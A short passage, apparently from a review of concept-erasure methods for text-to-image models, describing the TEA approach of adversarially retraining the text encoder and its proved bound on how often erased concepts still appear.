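Another text-encoder repair comes with a mathematical guarantee. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain the encoder so that a second network can't distinguish its outputs for prompts with the concept from its outputs for matching prompts without it. They prove that

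$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{other}} + \tfrac12 d ,$$

where the two $R$ terms are the rates at which each group of prompts produces the concept, and $d$ measures how well a classifier can tell the groups' encoder outputs apart. The bound applies to the distribution of concept prompts as a whole. It doesn't cover a single embedding that someone has optimised to be an exception.
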